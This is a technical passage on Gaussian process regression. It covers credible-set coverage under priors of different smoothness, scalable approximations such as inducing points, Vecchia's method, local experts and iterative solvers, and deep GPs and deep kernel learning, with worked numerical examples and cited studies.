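The posterior means for α = 0.9 and α = 1.1 are equally accurate, but the credible region nearly always contains the true function at α = 0.9 and almost never does at α = 1.1. At α = 3, the error of the posterior mean is almost 50 times the region's radius. A prior that is too smooth moves the posterior mean away from the true function by pulling the high-frequency coefficients towards zero, and it also narrows the posterior.

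Coverage can change this abruptly because the posterior for a whole function concentrates in a thin shell around its mean. A region almost always covers the true function if its radius is slightly larger than the actual error, and almost never does if its radius is slightly smaller. Intervals for the function's value at a single input have less extreme coverage, which settles between 95% and 100% if the prior is rough enough, now meaning α below β − 1/2.

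A very smooth prior can give wrong error bars whatever the truth is. *Bayesian recovery of the initial condition for the heat equation* (2011) considers the problem of inferring an earlier temperature profile from a later one, using priors whose variances fall exponentially with frequency. It reports that intervals from these priors have a limiting coverage of zero, even when the true profile is very smooth. The popular squared exponential kernel has a similarly rapid decay, though the theorem does not cover ordinary regression with it.

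Changing the scale of a prior can compensate for the wrong smoothness. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2007) found in *Bayesian inference with rescaled Gaussian process priors* that suitably rescaled GPs reach the best possible rates. According to Knapik and colleagues, rescaling can make a smooth prior behave like one of any roughness, but can make a rough prior behave like a smoother one only up to β = 1 + 2α. The right scale still depends on β, which is unknown in practice.

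### Choosing the smoothness from the data

The usual solution is to pick the α with the highest marginal likelihood. The posterior then approaches the truth at nearly the best rate for every β in a wide range. In *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) asked whether the posterior's error bars are also correct.

Szabó and colleagues found that whether the error bars are correct depends on coefficients the data cannot reveal. At any sample size, noise hides the coefficients above a certain frequency, so the method has to extrapolate from those below it. If the function has a long run of zeros just below that frequency and larger coefficients above it, the marginal likelihood favours a prior that is too smooth, and the credible region is too narrow. In a simulation, they used a function with coefficients of 8, 2 and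 −2 at positions 1, 3 and 50, and zeros at all other positions the data could reach. For some sample sizes, the posterior mean was far from the function and the region around it was very narrow.

They called such functions "inconvenient truths", and proved a positive result for functions without such gaps. The condition, which they named the polished tail, is that for every N beyond some point,

θ_N² + θ_(N+1)² + … ≤ L₀ (θ_N² + … + θ_(2N)²)

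for some constant L₀. The coefficients from N to 2N must account for at least a fixed share of everything from N upwards. For these functions, coverage tends to 100% once the modeller multiplies the region's radius by a large enough constant L, and the width still has the best possible order.

The constant is necessary because even for well-behaved functions, the error in the estimate of β shrinks only like 1/log n. That changes the width by a constant factor, and the table shows that a small change is enough to lose coverage. Nickl (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, objected that a practitioner has no way of knowing L, and would rather plot 95% of the posterior draws and discard the rest. Szabó and colleagues plotted the draws this way in the simulation with a well-behaved function, and coverage looked good without any widening.

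How much the inconvenient truths matter is partly a judgement. Two arguments suggest that they matter little, since each of the priors gives them probability zero and excluding them hardly makes estimation easier. But the first argument again relies on the prior, whose reliability is in question. In their reply, *Rejoinder to discussions of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015), Szabó and colleagues accepted that a function is well behaved only relative to a method. They also showed that averaging over α, as a full Bayesian would, gives the same coverage results as maximising.

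No other method can do much better. The statistician Mark Low proved in 1997 that, in general, a procedure cannot keep its coverage across many levels of smoothness and also give regions of the best width at each level. Nickl explained that a region that is narrow for smooth functions and still covers rough ones could be used to test whether the function is smooth, but some rough functions are so close to smooth ones that no test can separate them at a given sample size. A method can therefore learn the smoothness well enough to estimate the function without being able to determine how accurate the estimate is.

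Nickl and Ismaël Castillo instead changed the shape of the region. They replaced balls, which weight errors at all frequencies equally, with ellipsoids that give less weight to high frequencies, and obtained coverage of exactly 95% in the limit. Szabó and colleagues doubted that this solves the original problem, because it hides the bias. In simulations the two kinds of region looked almost identical.

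### Wrong noise models and wrong kernels

All these theorems assume that the model describes the noise correctly. If it does not, more data may not fix the error bars. Suppose a modeller averages many measurements of a constant and fixes the noise variance at a quarter of its true value. The 95% intervals are then half as wide as they should be and cover the constant 67% of the time at any large sample size.

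Estimating the noise from the data fixes that case, but not one in which the noise varies. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 for half of the inputs and 1.5 for the other half, a model with a single noise level will estimate it at about 1.12. Its 95% intervals for new measurements will then cover almost 100% of those in the less noisy half and 86% of those in the noisier half. Overall coverage is 93%, close to the intended 95%, so a check of average coverage would miss most of the problem.

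A more flexible noise model is not always safer. Diaconis and Freedman studied measurements of an unknown quantity with errors from an unknown symmetric distribution. They analysed another statistician's proposal to give that distribution a Dirichlet process prior centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy. The prior can approximate any symmetric distribution, yet when no two measurements are equal, the estimate can behave as if the errors were known to be Cauchy. For certain error distributions with three peaks, it then settles on one of two wrong values, each about half the time, even though the mean and median both converge to the right value. The Bayesian estimate also converges to the right value if the error distribution has a single peak.

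A kernel can be wrong in ways other than its smoothness. A kernel with one length-scale treats the function as equally variable everywhere. If the true function is almost flat in one region and has a sharp peak in another, a compromise length-scale makes the error bars too wide on the flat part and too narrow at the peak. A region for the whole function can hide this because, as Nickl pointed out, a ball may contain the true function even where the function briefly lies outside the plotted posterior draws. Choosing settings by marginal likelihood does not help if no setting of the kernel fits both parts. The posterior then settles on the closest function or noise level the model allows, and later work on language models calls the remaining gap capacity error.

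### The case for rougher priors

Diaconis and Freedman reported that Bayesians commonly responded to the early counterexamples by saying, "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." Their example with the Dirichlet prior was partly a response to this objection, since practising Bayesians had suggested priors of that kind.

Knapik and colleagues offered a better defence of Gaussian priors, calling Cox's conclusion misleading by itself because coverage depends on both the prior and the truth, through the same trade-off between bias and variance that governs non-Bayesian smoothing methods. The failures come from priors that are too smooth, so a modeller can avoid them by choosing a prior slightly rougher than the truth. In the table, lowering α from 1 to 0.9 raises the error by only 6% and widens the region by about a fifth.

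The loss of accuracy is larger when the modeller knows less. In the same example, a cautious choice of α = 0.5 roughly triples the error. Because the error also falls more slowly as data is added, it takes about 90 times as much data to make up the difference.

Later theorems extend the pattern beyond Freedman's simplified setting. Gugushvili, van der Vaart and Yan (2018), in *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations*, found it with a finite number of separate observations. Priors that were too smooth gave zero coverage, while rougher ones gave very conservative regions. Baek and Papagiannouli (2024), in *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors*, studied problems in which the data depend on the unknown function through a nonlinear physical law. One of their examples is the flow of fluid through porous ground, which matters for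 predicting how radioactive waste spreads from underground stores. They proved that intervals for certain averages of the unknown function cover at least as often as stated if the function is smooth enough and the prior is compatible with the physical law. The user has to justify the smoothness assumption from knowledge of the ground, because the measurements alone cannot confirm it.

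## Making Gaussian processes work on large datasets

A modeller who has settled on a prior still has to compute the posterior, and for a GP the cost rises steeply with the amount of data. The regression formulas need the matrix K + σ²I, which has n² entries for n training points. Factorising this matrix, which is the usual way to apply its inverse, takes about n³/3 operations. At eight bytes per entry, the requirements are:

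| Training points | Memory for the matrix | Operations to factorise it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 gigabytes | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 100,000 | 80 gigabytes | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 8 terabytes | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10,000,000 | 800 terabytes | 3 × 10²⁰ |

At 10¹³ operations per second, factorising the million-point matrix would take about nine hours. Memory is the tighter limit, because a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes can hold only 1% of that matrix. Choosing kernel settings by marginal likelihood requires repeated factorisations, because every new setting changes the matrix. Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence noted in *Gaussian Processes for Big Data* (2013) that GP researchers traditionally called a dataset large if it had more than a few thousand points.

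Researchers have found several ways to reduce the cost. Most of them change the error bars as well as the predictions.

### Inducing points

Nearby observations of a smooth function largely repeat one another, so the function's values at a few well-placed inputs can summarise many observations. An inducing-point method chooses m such inputs, with m much smaller than n. Write A for the matrix of kernel values among the inducing points, and B for the n-by-m matrix of kernel values between the training inputs and the inducing points. The method replaces K with

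Q = B A⁻¹ Bᵀ

The computer never has to store Q in full. Computing time grows as nm² and memory as nm, so a million observations and 1,000 inducing points require about 10¹² operations and 8 gigabytes.

In 2009, Michalis Titsias derived a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood that the computer can evaluate at this cost:

log p(y) ≥ log N(y; 0, Q + σ²I) − tr(K − Q)/(2σ²)

Here N(y; 0, V) is the density of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance V, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry of K − Q is the variance that remains in the function's value at one training input once its values at the inducing points are known. The gap between the two sides measures how far the approximate posterior is from the exact one. For fixed kernel settings, moving the inducing points to raise the bound therefore brings the approximation closer to the exact posterior.

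The bound is less reliable for choosing the kernel settings. With too few inducing points, maximising it tends to overestimate the noise. Suppose there is a single observation, y = 1, the kernel is exp(−d²/2), and one inducing point lies at distance 0.5 from the observation, which leaves a variance of 0.22 unexplained there. If the noise variance is 0.1, the log marginal likelihood is −1.42 and the bound is −2.53. If it is 0.5, they are −1.46 and −1.65. The marginal likelihood is slightly higher with the smaller noise variance, but the bound is clearly higher with the larger one, because its last term divides the unexplained variance by the noise variance. The model then treats part of the signal as noise and gives intervals for new measurements that are too wide.

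Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2019), in *Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression*, studied how many inducing points are enough. With the squared exponential kernel and normally distributed inputs in D dimensions, the approximation converges to the exact posterior if the number of inducing points grows in proportion to (log n)^D, where n is the number of data points. For a million data points, leaving out an unknown constant, this formula gives about 14 inducing points in one dimension but about 500,000, half the dataset, in five. The computational saving can therefore disappear quickly as the number of input dimensions rises.

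Rougher kernels also need more inducing variables. With a single input variable and a kernel whose functions have only one derivative, Burt and colleagues' argument requires slightly more than the cube root of n inducing variables. For functions with no derivatives, it guarantees no saving. According to the coverage theorems, a prior slightly rougher than the truth is safer for the error bars, but it takes more computation to approximate.

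Keeping m fixed while the data grow makes the approximation worse. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) showed that in certain cases the approximation must be poor unless the number of inducing variables grows fast enough. People often add inducing points until the lower bound stops rising, but Burt and colleagues pointed out that this does not guarantee a small gap. A safer check is to compare the lower bound with an upper bound that Titsias published in 2014, because the approximation is good if the two are close.

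Titsias's method uses the whole dataset every time it evaluates its bound. Hensman and colleagues kept an explicit Gaussian distribution over the values at the inducing points, which turns the bound into a sum with one term per observation. A random batch of data is enough to estimate that sum, as in neural network training, so the amount of computation per step no longer depends on the size of the dataset. They tested the method, now known as the stochastic variational GP (SVGP), on 75,000 apartment sales in England and Wales, predicting the logarithm of the price from latitude and longitude. With 800 inducing points, its mean squared error was 0.426, compared with 0.503 for ordinary GPs fitted to random subsets of 1,000 sales. The same technique later made it practical to train deep GPs and learned kernels.

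### Neighbours, grids and local experts

A method can use only the data near each prediction instead of summarising the whole dataset. The probability of all the outputs equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. In 1988, A. V. Vecchia proposed conditioning each output on only a few of the earlier ones, usually the nearest. With 30 neighbours, each step needs a 30-by-30 matrix, and the total computation grows in proportion to n.

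A GP that predicts from only the 30 nearest observations can still be well calibrated, because it applies Bayes' rule correctly to those observations. If the prior is right, its intervals have the stated coverage, though they are wider than they would be with the full dataset. The loss of precision is greatest when the noise is large and the function varies slowly, since hundreds of distant measurements could then help average out the noise.

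Another approach uses a grid to speed up matrix multiplication. On a regular grid, a kernel that depends only on the difference between inputs gives a matrix whose values repeat along each diagonal, which fast Fourier transforms can multiply by quickly. Structured kernel interpolation places a grid over the input space and interpolates between the grid and the data. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions but 10 billion in five, so the method suits problems with few input dimensions.

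A further option is to divide the data into groups, fit a separate GP to each, and combine the predictions. Researchers call the separate GPs local experts. In the common version that Ong, Barucca and colleagues (2026) examined in *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models*, the combined variance s² comes from

1/s² = w₁/s₁² + w₂/s₂² + …

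where s₁², s₂², … are the local variances and the weights sum to one. The result is an average of the experts' precisions (a precision is one divided by a variance), so it does not reflect the total amount of data. Suppose 100 measurements of an unknown constant have noise variance 1, the prior variance is also 1, and 10 experts receive 10 measurements each. Every expert reports a variance of 1/11 = 0.091, and so does the combination. The correct variance is 1/101 = 0.0099, so the error bars are three times too wide. Adding the precisions instead would give 1/110, which is slightly too small because it counts the prior ten times. Another method, the Bayesian committee machine, corrects for the repeated prior, but it requires all experts to share the same kernel settings.

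Ong and colleagues measured the effect on a test function with 10 inputs and 5,000 data points. Using groups of 200 reduced training time from 48 seconds to 3 and increased the prediction error by only 4%, but the calibration error, which compares the stated and actual sizes of errors, rose from 0.057 to 0.245. To correct the variances, they multiplied each expert's variance v by (1 + v/σ²)^(−0.32), where σ² is the noise variance. This factor is a cautious estimate of how much the data in the other groups would have reduced v. Across ten datasets, the correction lowered the calibration error by 12.0% on average and the negative log-likelihood by 2.3%. It can be far too small, however, because it depends on v and σ² but not on the number of observations in the other groups. For the unknown constant, it reduces the variance only from 0.091 to 0.088.

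### Iterative solvers

Computing the predictive mean requires only the vector (K + σ²I)⁻¹y, not the inverse matrix. The conjugate gradient method starts from a guess for this vector and improves it in steps, each of which multiplies K + σ²I by one vector. Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, computed the matrix in blocks of rows and discarded each block after using it in the multiplication, so the memory needed grows like n instead of n². With a million points, each step takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, and far fewer than n steps are usually enough. To reduce the number of steps, they first transformed the problem with a preconditioner, an approximation to the matrix that takes little computation.

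Wang and colleagues trained a GP on 1.3 million measurements of household electricity use in 72 minutes on eight GPUs. Preparing it for prediction took another 3.4 hours, after which it could make 1,000 predictions in less than a second. They called the method exact because the user can make the numerical error as small as desired, for any kernel. They applied this standard to the predictions but not to the choice of kernel settings. They first fitted the settings to 10,000 points, then adjusted them three times on the full dataset, accepting a relative error of 1 from the solver. That tolerance is so loose that an answer of all zeros would meet it, but they found that it had little effect on the final model's performance.

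With exact GPs available at this scale, Wang and colleagues could measure what the approximations had cost. Four of their twelve datasets show the range of results. Lower values are better in every column:

| Dataset | Training points | Error, exact GP | Error, SVGP | NLL, exact GP | NLL, SVGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin40K | 25,600 | 0.099 | 0.268 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| KEGGU | 40,708 | 0.118 | 0.124 | −0.42 | −0.67 |
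| 3DRoad | 278,319 | 0.101 | 0.481 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| HouseElectric | 1,311,539 | 0.055 | 0.084 | −0.15 | −1.01 |

The exact GP had the lowest root-mean-square error on ten of the twelve datasets, but the best negative log-likelihood (NLL) on only five. Although its predictions were usually more accurate, its error bars were often worse. On the electricity data, the likely cause is that Wang and colleagues forced the noise to be at least 0.1 to keep the calculation stable. If this was a variance, the stated standard deviation was at least 0.32, almost six times the typical error of 0.055. A Gaussian with those values would have an NLL of −0.22, close to the reported −0.15. If the standard deviation had matched the error, the NLL would have been about −1.5, better than SVGP's.

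Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can replace conjugate gradients. Lin, Antorán and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that it often gives accurate predictions long before it reaches the exact solution. The resulting distributions are guaranteed to be close to the true posterior where data are plentiful and far from any data, but not in between, at the edges of the data, where a user may most want to know how quickly to stop trusting the model. Lin, Padhy and colleagues (2023) introduced a simpler algorithm in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Gaussian Processes Done Right*. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), it matched or improved on conjugate gradients on standard benchmarks with up to two million observations. It also allowed a GP to match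 graph neural networks at predicting how strongly molecules bind to a target. Researchers have since used iterative solvers to apply kernels derived from infinite networks to five million examples.

### Counting unfinished computation as uncertainty

A solver that stops early leaves an error in the prediction, and the usual variance formula ignores it. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, proposed adding this error to the reported variance. They treat the unknown vector (K + σ²I)⁻¹y as a random quantity and update its distribution after each computation. In each step, the algorithm chooses a weighting of the data points, called an action, and learns one number about the solution. If S is the matrix whose columns are the actions so far, the reported variance is

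k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ C c(x), where C = S (Sᵀ(K + σ²I)S)⁻¹ Sᵀ

The total variance is the exact posterior variance plus the computational uncertainty, which shrinks to zero as the calculation finishes. Evaluating the sum takes little computation, although computing either part separately would require the full inverse.

Suppose we have observations at 0 and 1, with noise variance 0.1 and kernel exp(−d²/2), and want to predict the value at 0.5. The exact posterior variance is 0.09. If the first step uses only the observation at 0, the reported variance is 0.29, of which 0.20 is computational uncertainty. If the first step instead uses the sum of the two outputs, the reported variance is already 0.09, because by symmetry the sum contains all the information the data provide about the midpoint.

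Wenger and colleagues showed that suitable actions give versions of standard methods, such as conjugate gradients and inducing points, with computational uncertainty included. Ordinary SVGP may understate the function's variance where the inducing points do not coincide with the data, but the variance in their inducing-point version is never below that of the exact posterior. They also proved that the combined variance gives a worst-case bound on the error for functions whose norm is bounded in the space the kernel generates. This guarantee, like the others, depends on a suitable kernel.

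The combined posterior is the ordinary GP posterior given the weighted sums Sᵀy instead of the full data. If the algorithm chooses the actions without looking at the outputs, the intervals are therefore calibrated under the prior, for the same reason that nearest-neighbour predictions are. Conjugate gradients use the outputs to choose actions, so this argument doesn't apply to them. In *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2024) reported that the most common version gives error bars that are sometimes far too wide. They proved that a calibrated solver produces a calibrated GP, and built such a GP using Gauss–Seidel, an older iterative method. This GP compared well with existing approaches when the user wanted few predictions and ran few iterations.

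The original method took time proportional to n². *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) reduced this to linear time by limiting how many data points each action can involve, and trained on up to 1.8 million points in a few hours on one GPU. Its training procedure was also less prone than SVGP's to choose kernel settings that oversmooth the function and treat its variation as noise. *Affine Tracing* (2026) describes the approach as an emerging use of probabilistic linear solvers.

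### Exact inference under a special kernel

Conjugate gradients can compute exact predictions under any kernel. Other recent methods are exact only because they use a kernel that makes the calculation easy. A compactly supported kernel, for example, equals zero beyond a set distance. If most pairs of data points are farther apart than that, the covariance matrix is mostly zeros, and sparse linear algebra can handle it quickly. The squared exponential kernel doesn't allow this speedup because it never reaches zero, which makes its covariance matrix full.

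Noack, Risser and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *gp2Scale*, using kernels whose range can vary across the input space and that can also link selected distant regions. They argue that covariance matrices are full only because standard kernels make them so, and that training a flexible kernel can reveal which pairs of points are unrelated. The GPUs still compute the covariance for every pair of points, in blocks, but keep only the nonzero entries. In a timing test with 200,000 points and a very sparse matrix, computing the entries took about 10 of the 11 seconds per iteration.

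The largest run used 10 million temperature measurements from across the United States, for which a full matrix would take 800 terabytes. On 1,024 GPUs, each iteration of the search for kernel settings took 477 seconds, and Noack and colleagues estimated that a complete run would need about a week. They stopped after 100 iterations on the full data, having also run about 500 on a subset of a million points. To keep the search short, they used a simple kernel with a fixed range. The error was 2.851, compared with 2.860 for a Vecchia approximation that used 10 neighbours and ran for 5.2 hours on a single processor core. The 0.3% difference comes from one run, and they did not report how accurate the error bars were. The run shows that a GP of this size is feasible, but not that exact inference was worth the extra computation.

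The flexible kernels did better on 20,000 measurements of elevation in the United States, where mountains and plains need different length-scales. Their error was 136, compared with 150 for Vecchia and 267 for SVGP. Their continuous ranked probability score, which measures the quality of the whole predictive distribution (lower is better), was 64, compared with 78 for Vecchia and 148 for SVGP. SVGP had only 100 inducing points, which may partly explain its worse results. Noack and colleagues recommend approximate methods when time or hardware is limited, and their own method for densely sampled functions whose behaviour varies by location.

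*Adaptive multi-resolution Gaussian processes* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from basis functions instead of a kernel. Each training point has one basis function. A few cover the whole input space and capture broad trends, while most cover only a small area. The covariance matrix is full, because the broad functions link every pair of points, but a related matrix with the same information is sparse. Training on n points takes time proportional to n log² n. With 5 million points and two input variables, it took two to three minutes on 16 processors. An earlier sparse-kernel method from Noack's group took more than 24 hours on 256 GPUs for a dataset of the same size.

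The faster method gives error bars that are too narrow. With n basis functions and n noiseless observations, the data determine every weight, so the variance is zero even in the gaps between observations. Cao and colleagues fix this by adding one more basis function that is zero at every training point and grows with distance from the data. The error bars then widen in the gaps, but how fast they widen depends on a constant that the user sets rather than one learned from the outputs. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the variance may be inaccurate. Their method also does not tune its settings to the data, and a Vecchia approximation with tuned length-scales was more accurate on six of eight test functions.

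Exact inference with a special kernel solves the chosen model without approximation, but it relies on a simplified prior, and the posterior variance does not account for errors caused by that simplification. For example, if a kernel gives zero covariance to distant points that are in fact related, the GP's intervals will be correct under the assumed model even though that model is wrong.

### Where Gaussian processes are in routine use

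GPs remain a standard choice in several fields, often where datasets are small enough for the original formulas. One is Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting of an expensive process, such as the recipe for a material or the training settings of a neural network. After each trial, the method updates a GP and uses its mean and variance to pick the next one. Suppose the best result so far is 0.9. One candidate has a predicted value of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while another has 0.6 and 0.5. Under the Gaussian predictions, the first has a 2% chance of beating 0.9 and the second a 27% chance, so the second may be the better one to try despite its lower mean. Inaccurate standard deviations would therefore misdirect the search. Since each trial is expensive, there may be only a few hundred, and the matrix for 200 trials takes up just 320 kilobytes.

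Emulation works similarly. A climate or engineering simulator may take hours per run, so researchers run it at selected settings and fit a GP to predict its output everywhere else. The GP's variance shows where another run would help most. *AutoEmulate* (Jersakova, Greenbury and colleagues, 2026) presents software for this purpose from the Alan Turing Institute. In economics, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) teaches GP emulation for models that combine the climate and the economy. Researchers can use such an emulator to search for a good carbon tax without solving the full model thousands of times. Simulators suit GPs because many are deterministic, which leaves little noise to model, and because researchers can check the error bars by running the simulator again.

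Spatial statisticians have long used GP regression, which they call kriging, to map quantities such as ore deposits, rainfall and temperature from scattered measurements. The inputs are location and sometimes time, so distance has a clear physical meaning and a fixed kernel can often measure similarity well. These datasets can be very large, but nearby measurements usually carry most of the information about a location, which is why Vecchia's approximation works so well for them.

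## Deep Gaussian processes and learned kernels

Distance is a much poorer guide to similarity between photographs than between places on a map, so a GP for photographs needs the learned features that MacKay worried about losing. Researchers have mainly tried to provide them by stacking several GPs or by putting a neural network inside the kernel.

### Stacking Gaussian processes

Damianou and Lawrence (2012) proposed using the outputs of one GP as the inputs of another in *Deep Gaussian Processes*. A deep GP with two layers computes f₂(f₁(x)), where f₁ usually has several outputs, each with its own GP prior. The first layer can warp the inputs so that a simple kernel is enough in the second. For example, a squared exponential kernel with a single length-scale is a poor match for a function that jumps at x = 0 and is flat elsewhere. If f₁ rises steeply at 0 and hardly changes elsewhere, f₂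 can be smooth. Damianou and Lawrence chose the number of layers with a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, which favoured five layers for a dataset of only 150 images of handwritten digits.

Stacking GPs rules out exact inference. Let h be the list of values of f₁ at the training inputs, taking f₁ to have one output. If the modeller knew h, the outputs y would be Gaussian and the usual formulas would apply. Since h is unknown, the marginal likelihood is an average over all its possible values:

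p(y) = ∫ N(y; 0, K₂(h) + σ²I) N(h; 0, K₁) dh

where K₁ and K₂(h) are the kernel matrices of the two layers. This integral has no closed form, because h appears inside the inverse and the determinant of a matrix. The posterior can also have several peaks. If K₂ depends only on distances, reversing the sign of every value in h leaves it unchanged, so every explanation of the data has an equally probable mirror image.

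Damianou and Lawrence approximated the posterior with a distribution that treats each layer's inputs as independent of the previous layer's outputs. Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017), in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, argued that this approximation is likely to understate the variance. They also found that training tended to leave layers with almost no signal relative to the noise.

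Their own method keeps the dependence between layers. Each layer has its own inducing points and an adjustable Gaussian distribution over the function's values there. Given these, layer l supplies a mean μ_l and a variance v_l for any single input, without needing the other data points. To draw a sample for a training input x, the computer starts with h₀ = x and repeats

h_l = μ_l(h_(l−1)) + ε_l √v_l(h_(l−1))

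up to the last layer, drawing a new standard Gaussian number ε_l each time. Training maximises a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood:

Σ E[log p(yᵢ | fᵢ)] − Σ KL(q_l, p_l)

The first sum runs over the data and rewards fit, where fᵢ is the last layer's value for input i. The second runs over the layers and penalises each adjustable Gaussian q_l for differing from its prior p_l, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method is "doubly stochastic" because it estimates the expectations from random samples and the sum over the data from a random batch. It predicts by averaging the Gaussians from several samples, so the predictive distribution can be skewed or have two peaks.

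Salimbeni and Deisenroth trained deep GPs on up to a billion New York taxi journeys. A five-layer model with 100 inducing points per layer predicted journey times with 19% lower error than a single GP with 500 inducing points, and usually took less time per training step. On eight smaller datasets, the deepest model had the best test log-likelihood on five and matched a single GP on the other three. But an ordinary five-layer neural network did better on 11 million simulated particle collisions, ranking a random signal event above a random background event 88.5% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the best deep GP.

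### Collapse in very deep stacks

Adding layers can make the prior less flexible. Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks*, studied functions drawn from deep GP priors. With one input and one output per layer, the slope of the whole function is the product of the layers' slopes, by the chain rule. Under a squared exponential kernel, the layers' slopes are independent Gaussian variables. If their standard deviation is 1.25, the average size of the overall slope stays at 1 however many layers there are. But after ten layers a typical slope is only about 0.017, and rare, very steep sections account for the average. The functions are nearly flat almost everywhere, with occasional jumps.

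With several outputs per layer, the slopes form matrices, and multiplying many random matrices leaves one direction much stronger than the rest. The final output then responds to only one property of the input at any point. *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* (2017) shows when even that response disappears. If each layer has m outputs, kernel variance σ² and length-scale w, each layer multiplies the expected squared distance between two points by at most mσ²/w², so the distance shrinks towards zero with depth when this factor is below 1. At 0.5, 20 layers shrink the expected squared distance by a factor of at least about a million.

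Duvenaud and colleagues fixed the collapse by feeding the original input into every layer, as Neal had suggested. With this change, even 50-layer priors with five outputs per layer stayed sensitive to several directions. Their simulations also showed little collapse for hundreds of layers when each layer had more than 100 outputs. But very wide layers cause a different problem. *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021) showed that they make a deep GP approach an ordinary GP.

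Chernobrovkina and Grünewälder (2025) found in *Support Collapse of Deep Gaussian Processes with Polynomial Kernels* that, without careful tuning, deep Gaussian process priors with polynomial kernels either shrink rapidly towards zero with depth or give almost no probability to small functions.

Salimbeni and Deisenroth tried to avoid collapse by changing the prior mean of the inner layers from zero to a linear function, so that each layer passes its input on by default. This became standard in deep GP software, but Sáez-Maldonado, Maroñas and Hernández-Lobato (2026) showed in *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization* that it works for a different reason. People use the linear mean even in two-layer models, which are far too shallow for Duvenaud's problem, and Damianou and Lawrence had trained five layers without it. The linear mean helps at the start of training.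 With a zero mean and the usual starting values, the inner layers pass on little information about the input, and training can then settle on a solution in which the approximate posterior equals the prior and the model explains all the data as noise. Error bars from such a model may have reasonable coverage, but they are uninformative because they are the same for every input.

Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues kept the zero mean and changed only the starting values, so that each inner layer initially behaves like a linear one. In tests on synthetic data and eight standard datasets, this method prevented the collapse and predicted about as well as the linear mean, sometimes better. The modeller can then choose a prior that suits the problem instead of one that suits the training algorithm.

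### Learning functions made of simpler functions

Depth has a provable advantage when the true function is a composition of simpler ones. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors*, considered functions computed in several steps, where each component of step i has smoothness βᵢ and depends on only tᵢ variables. If every βᵢ is at least 1, their posterior's error shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like the slowest of the rates

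n^(−βᵢ/(2βᵢ + tᵢ))

No method can guarantee a faster rate, up to logarithmic factors. For example, if a function of ten variables combines them two at a time, using components of smoothness 2, the rate is n^(−1/3), or 0.01 for a million observations. For an arbitrary function of ten variables with the same smoothness, the best possible rate is n^(−1/7), or 0.14. Other researchers had proved that ordinary GPs learn some compositions more slowly than the best rate, by a factor that grows as a power of n.

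The prior in this theorem differs from the deep GPs in common software. It first assigns a probability to every possible structure, which specifies which components depend on which variables, and strongly penalises complicated structures. It then restricts the GP in each step to bounded, sufficiently smooth functions, because composing unrestricted GPs can produce wild functions. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber called their analysis a proof of concept, since searching all the structures and enforcing the restrictions would take too much computation. The theorem describes how fast the posterior approaches the truth, but it doesn't establish whether the posterior's intervals have the right coverage. *Posterior contraction rates for constrained deep Gaussian processes* (2021) proved similar results for classification and for estimating probability densities.

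### A neural network inside the kernel

The other approach, deep kernel learning, keeps a single GP but applies a neural network g to its inputs. The kernel becomes k(g(x), g(x′)), so two photographs count as similar if the network gives them similar features. The modeller treats the network's weights, perhaps millions of them, as kernel parameters and chooses them by maximising the marginal likelihood. The 2015 paper *Deep Kernel Learning* claimed that this calibrates the model's complexity automatically, without additional protection against overfitting.

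Ober and colleagues challenged that claim, starting from the formula for the marginal likelihood. Write the kernel as s² times a kernel k̂, where s² is the signal variance, and the noise variance as s²τ. With M = K̂ + τI, where K̂ is the matrix of k̂ values between training inputs, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

−(n/2) log s² − ½ log |M| − yᵀM⁻¹y/(2s²)

Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives s² = yᵀM⁻¹y/n. Substituting this into the last term, which measures the fit to the data, gives −n/2 regardless of the network, so two trained kernels can differ only in the other two terms. Ober and colleagues argued that s² can be reduced only a little, so training mainly reduces the determinant |M|. The determinant is smaller when the data points are more correlated, so training pushes a flexible network to make all the points look alike, including those that should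 not.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, replied that this argument treats s² as fixed. The best s² depends on the kernel and the data, so the first term still measures fit. If it didn't, they pointed out, even an ordinary squared exponential kernel would always learn a huge length-scale and fit almost straight lines.

An example with two data points illustrates their reply. Let τ be 0.1, so the last term is −1 for any kernel. If both outputs are 1, raising the correlation between the points from 0 to 0.99 raises the log marginal likelihood by 1.47. If the outputs are 1 and −1, the same change lowers it by 1.47, because s² has to rise from 0.9 to 9.1. The marginal likelihood still penalises correlation between points whose outputs disagree.

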